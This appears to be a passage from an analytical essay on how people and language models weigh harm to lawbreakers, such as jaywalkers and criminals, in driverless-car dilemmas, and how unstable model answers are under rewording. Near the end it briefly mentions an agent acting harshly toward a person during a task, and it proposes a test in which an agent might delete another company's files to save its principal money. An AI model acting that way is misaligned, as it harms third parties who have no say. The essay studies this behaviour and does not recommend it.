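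The shift was fairly small. In Krügel and Uhl's regression, going from equal numbers to five passengers against one moved the car by roughly nine steps. People chose similar positions when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, although earlier surveys about crashes in which death was certain had found that people wanted cars to protect their own passengers.

Krügel and Uhl did not vary whether anyone was breaking a rule. Researchers could easily test this with the same slider, for example by putting a cyclist who is riding the wrong way on one side of the car. The result would be much more relevant to a delivery vehicle's speed than more data from dilemmas about who should die.

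A popular preference can be wrong. Moral Machine participants also tended to spare high-status people over low-status people, and people of healthy weight over overweight people. Hardly anyone would conclude that a car should brake less hard for an overweight man, and Germany's ethics commission prohibits distinctions by physical constitution. Lawfulness may be different because it concerns what people do and not who they are, but then that difference is the reason to give less weight to harm to rule-breakers, and the survey adds little.

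### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analyzed 15 million Moral Machine decisions about which pedestrians to save. They trained a neural network to predict the choices, then improved a simpler, interpretable model until it predicted them about as well. A model based only on the characters in each group predicted 71.9% of choices. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%, and the final model reached 76.8%.

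The 75.6% model subtracts a fixed penalty from a whole group for crossing illegally, rather than discounting each person in it. Suppose each person is worth one point and the penalty is half a point. One illegal crosser then counts for half as much as a legal one, but ten count for 9.5 points instead of 10. If each person were instead given a weight of 0.5, the ten would count for only 5. Agrawal and colleagues chose the fixed penalty at the start, so the model's success doesn't show that people reason this way. Still, the penalty is consistent with people's willingness to save ten lawbreakers rather than one other person.

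The readable model at first overestimated how often people would save a criminal over an animal. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues ran a new experiment in which people chose whether to save a dog or one of four men: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult. People saved the criminal 11% to 28% less often than the other men, and the gap appeared even when he was crossing legally.

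A criminal who crosses on a green light isn't breaking any rule at the time, so giving less weight to harm to him is a reaction to the kind of person he is, not to what he is doing. An agent that learned from such choices could pick up the same hostility. It might, for instance, give less weight to a seller's losses because of an old conviction unrelated to the sale.

People were more forgiving of children. In a second experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. Since both sides gained an adult, the choice should have stayed about the same. It did when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, people were generally less willing to save a child with an adult than a child alone.

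Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not know they are doing wrong, but expect adults to know better. This resembles Kauppinen's condition that a person is liable only if they were in a position to know about the danger. Software that lowered w for everyone crossing against the light would ignore the distinction people make between children and adults.

The third experiment is the most worrying for anyone who wants software to act on suspected violations. It compared legal and illegal crossings with crossings that had no signal, where participants couldn't tell whether a pedestrian was breaking the law. Participants treated crossings with no signal as about halfway between the other two when the car was heading toward a woman or an athlete, but almost like illegal crossings when it was heading toward a man or a large person.

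Agrawal and colleagues tentatively suggest that people wanted to save the woman or the athlete and interpreted the ambiguity to fit that preference. If so, some of the apparent concern for the law comes from existing preferences for certain people. A model trained on human judgments about who "probably" broke a rule would learn those preferences too.

### What experts and philosophers think

Engineers who build automated vehicles also care about who is breaking the rules, but they disagree about what the vehicle should do as a result. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing automated vehicles. In one scenario, a vehicle comes around a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers then changed the details, sometimes adding that one pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road.

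Ten experts considered obeying the rules most important, and ten talked about who bore the most responsibility or risk. One said they would program the car to strike "the person that's doing something illegal." Another called the concept of jaywalking "one of the most unethical things" because it takes public space away from people.

Responsibility also counted against passengers. In the other scenario, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which must either hit it and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Eight experts opposed swerving even when the interviewers put more people in the vehicle, because its occupants, unlike the pedestrian, had chosen the risk of traveling. This reasoning resembles Kauppinen's argument about Jerry, the careful car user, and does not support a principal-favoring policy.

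These interviews are better evidence of the experts' reasons than of how common each view is. The interviewers based their challenges on each expert's first answer, so the experts didn't all consider the same cases.

In *Morality on the road* (2025), Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy about more ordinary driving. In one story, a parent who is late for school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The parent is caring or abusive, and the trip ends well or with a minor accident. The driver's character, the driver's obedience to traffic rules and the outcome all affected how acceptable the philosophers found the driver's conduct. Pflanzer and colleagues found no sign that these effects depended on which moral theory a philosopher preferred.

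The question here was how well the driver behaved, not how much an injury to the driver would matter. A philosopher could condemn a parent for running a red light and still want every other vehicle to avoid hitting the parent's car if possible. Surveys that offer only a choice between two victims can't separate these judgments, because respondents can express disapproval only by choosing to hit the lawbreaker.

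### Language models on the same dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. GPT-4 favored law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than people do, while Llama 2 mildly favored saving the lawbreakers.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models. The table shows how much crossing legally raised the chance that a model spared a group of pedestrians.

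| Respondent | Effect of crossing legally |
|---|---|
| People | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | About 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 |
| Most GPT-4o models | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters | 0.5 |
| Gemma models | About 0 |

An effect of 0.8 is close to a fixed rule of sparing whoever obeyed the signal. The wording may be part of the reason, because the models got only text, which described the illegal crossers as "flouting the law by crossing on the red signal," while people saw a drawing in which the signal was one detail among many.

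These models are all out of date, and their figures can't be used to predict what current models would do. The change in GPT-3.5 still matters because it happened between versions of the same product. Within a few months, software that relied on GPT-3.5's judgment could have gone from strongly favoring law-abiding pedestrians to ignoring whether pedestrians obeyed the law, even if the company that made it changed none of its own code.

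In more recent work, larger models answered more like people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. He combined each configuration's nine preferences into a single measure of distance from the human average. A model with ten times as many parameters was typically about 21% closer. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

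A shorter distance is not always an improvement, although Takemoto calls it better alignment. Ignoring whether pedestrians were crossing legally would move a model further from people's choices, but so would ignoring their weight or social status. An impartial model that followed the German commission's rule on personal features would therefore look less aligned than one that shared people's prejudices. The combined distance also can't show whether larger models became harsher or more lenient toward lawbreakers.

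### GPT-4 and the jaywalkers

Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, tested five models on a dilemma in which a driverless car's brakes fail. The car can hit a barrier and endanger its passengers, or continue and hit pedestrians. Xu and colleagues combined different group sizes, ages, proportions of women and risks of death with legal or illegal crossing, and gave each model all 13,122 resulting scenarios.

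GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large saved the pedestrians every time, even when the pedestrians were jaywalking. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. Only GPT-4 saved the passengers often enough for Xu and colleagues to estimate what affected its choices.

Whether the pedestrians were crossing legally strongly affected GPT-4's choices, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Both the regression and a decision tree summarizing the choices link a higher value of the pedestrian-behavior variable to hitting the pedestrians. The methods section describes this variable as whether pedestrians are jaywalking, but the explanation of the tree treats a high value as law-abiding. Taken literally, that explanation would mean GPT-4 preferred to hit people who obeyed the law.

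The methods section is probably right. The paper lists law-abiding before jaywalking among its variables, which suggests that they were coded 0 and 1, respectively, and its discussion criticizes the models for blaming jaywalkers. Takemoto had also found that the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 favored the law-abiding.

If so, jaywalking multiplied the odds that GPT-4 would hit the pedestrians by about 14. GPT-4 rarely hit pedestrians at all, so even this large increase in the odds could leave the chance of hitting jaywalkers fairly low. For example, in a scenario where it had a 1% chance of hitting law-abiding pedestrians, the chance for jaywalkers would be about 13%.

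The decision tree also suggests that GPT-4 did not give jaywalkers' lives less weight than passengers' lives. It hit jaywalkers in two kinds of scenario, one where it predicted more than two passenger deaths and at most one pedestrian death, and another where it predicted more than three passenger deaths and at most 2.8 pedestrian deaths. An agent that gave every life equal weight would also hit the pedestrians in both. GPT-4 seems to have given pedestrians extra protection and withdrawn some of it from jaywalkers. A tree only approximates a model's choices, but this one is hard to reconcile with a large discount on jaywalkers' lives.

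Xu and colleagues also point out that jaywalking laws differ from place to place and are sometimes unclear. A model that reacts strongly to the word "jaywalking" may penalize someone for crossing in a way that is legal where the car is driving.

### Victims' earlier choices

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to rate the moral character of a woman in several versions of a story. In one, a man sexually assaulted her. In another, she first consented to intimacy, then wanted to stop, and he continued. Earlier research had found that people rate the woman's character lower when she had consented at first, but Liu found no such penalty in the models. This might suggest that newer models don't hold people's behavior against them.

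The evidence for this is weak. Only two of the five models, both versions of ChatGPT 5, gave ratings in both conditions. The others refused to give a rating in at least one. Both versions rated the woman 9 out of 9 each time, so neither rating could have been higher. The woman also hadn't broken any rule. At most, the result suggests that some models avoid one unfair way of judging victims. It can't offset the findings about illegal crossing, which come from choices about whose life to save.

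### Changing the labels

Many of these results depend on small details of wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models the same dilemmas about whom a car should hit, but in 16 formats. They swapped the order of the options, changed punctuation, or replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", none of which should affect the answer.

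Just changing the labels to letters altered 53% of Llama 2's answers and nearly reversed its apparent preferences. That makes its mild preference for lawbreakers in Takemoto's study hard to trust. The largest model in the test, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, changed about 20% of its answers. It gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

The last figure is a little less bad than it looks, because it is hard to give the same answer in all 16 formats. A model with a 90% chance of keeping its original answer in each of the other 15 formats would keep it in all of them only about 21% of the time. Random guessing would almost never produce 16 identical answers, so the Llama 3.1 model was responding partly to the content of the dilemmas.

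Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's first study had distributed most features unevenly between the two options. Pets, for example, appeared much more often in one position than in the other. A model that tended to pick the first option could therefore seem to have moral views. Lawfulness was the exception, since each position had about as many lawful as unlawful groups. The findings about lawfulness are therefore somewhat more reliable, but not completely so, because Oh and Demberg did not measure how often rewording changed choices that depended on lawfulness alone.

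The rewording tests included only models with openly available weights, so GPT-4's preferences may have been more stable. But even when Oh and Demberg balanced the options, GPT-4 chose the second one 59% of the time and the first 33%.

The models did much better when nobody had to die, answering accurately even when the wording changed. In one such scenario, the car can run over three elderly people who are crossing on red, or swerve and spare them with no downside for anyone. Braking for a jaywalker is more like this case than like a dilemma, although a real vehicle would lose at least a little time.

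### From answers to actions

In all of these experiments, a model answered a question about what a car should do. No model could itself harm a rule-breaker while doing a task. An agent doing a task may be harsher on people who get in its way, as MJ Rathbun was on Scott Shambaugh.

A better experiment could adapt the earlier example of an agent that clears space on a shared server. Researchers would tell the agent that another company's files are in the way, and that it can move them for $5 of its principal's money or delete them for free. The other company would have permission to keep its files there in half the runs and would be breaking the server's rules in the rest. Researchers would also vary how much the company would lose if the agent deleted the files, and keep everything else the same.

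If the agent starts moving the files once the loss is above $5 in both cases, it is impartial. If it starts at $10 in both, it favors its principal. If it starts at $5 for permitted files but at $50 for files that break the rules, it gives harm to the rule-breaker a weight of 0.1. The researchers would need to repeat the test with different wording, since Oh and Demberg's results suggest that they could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single version.
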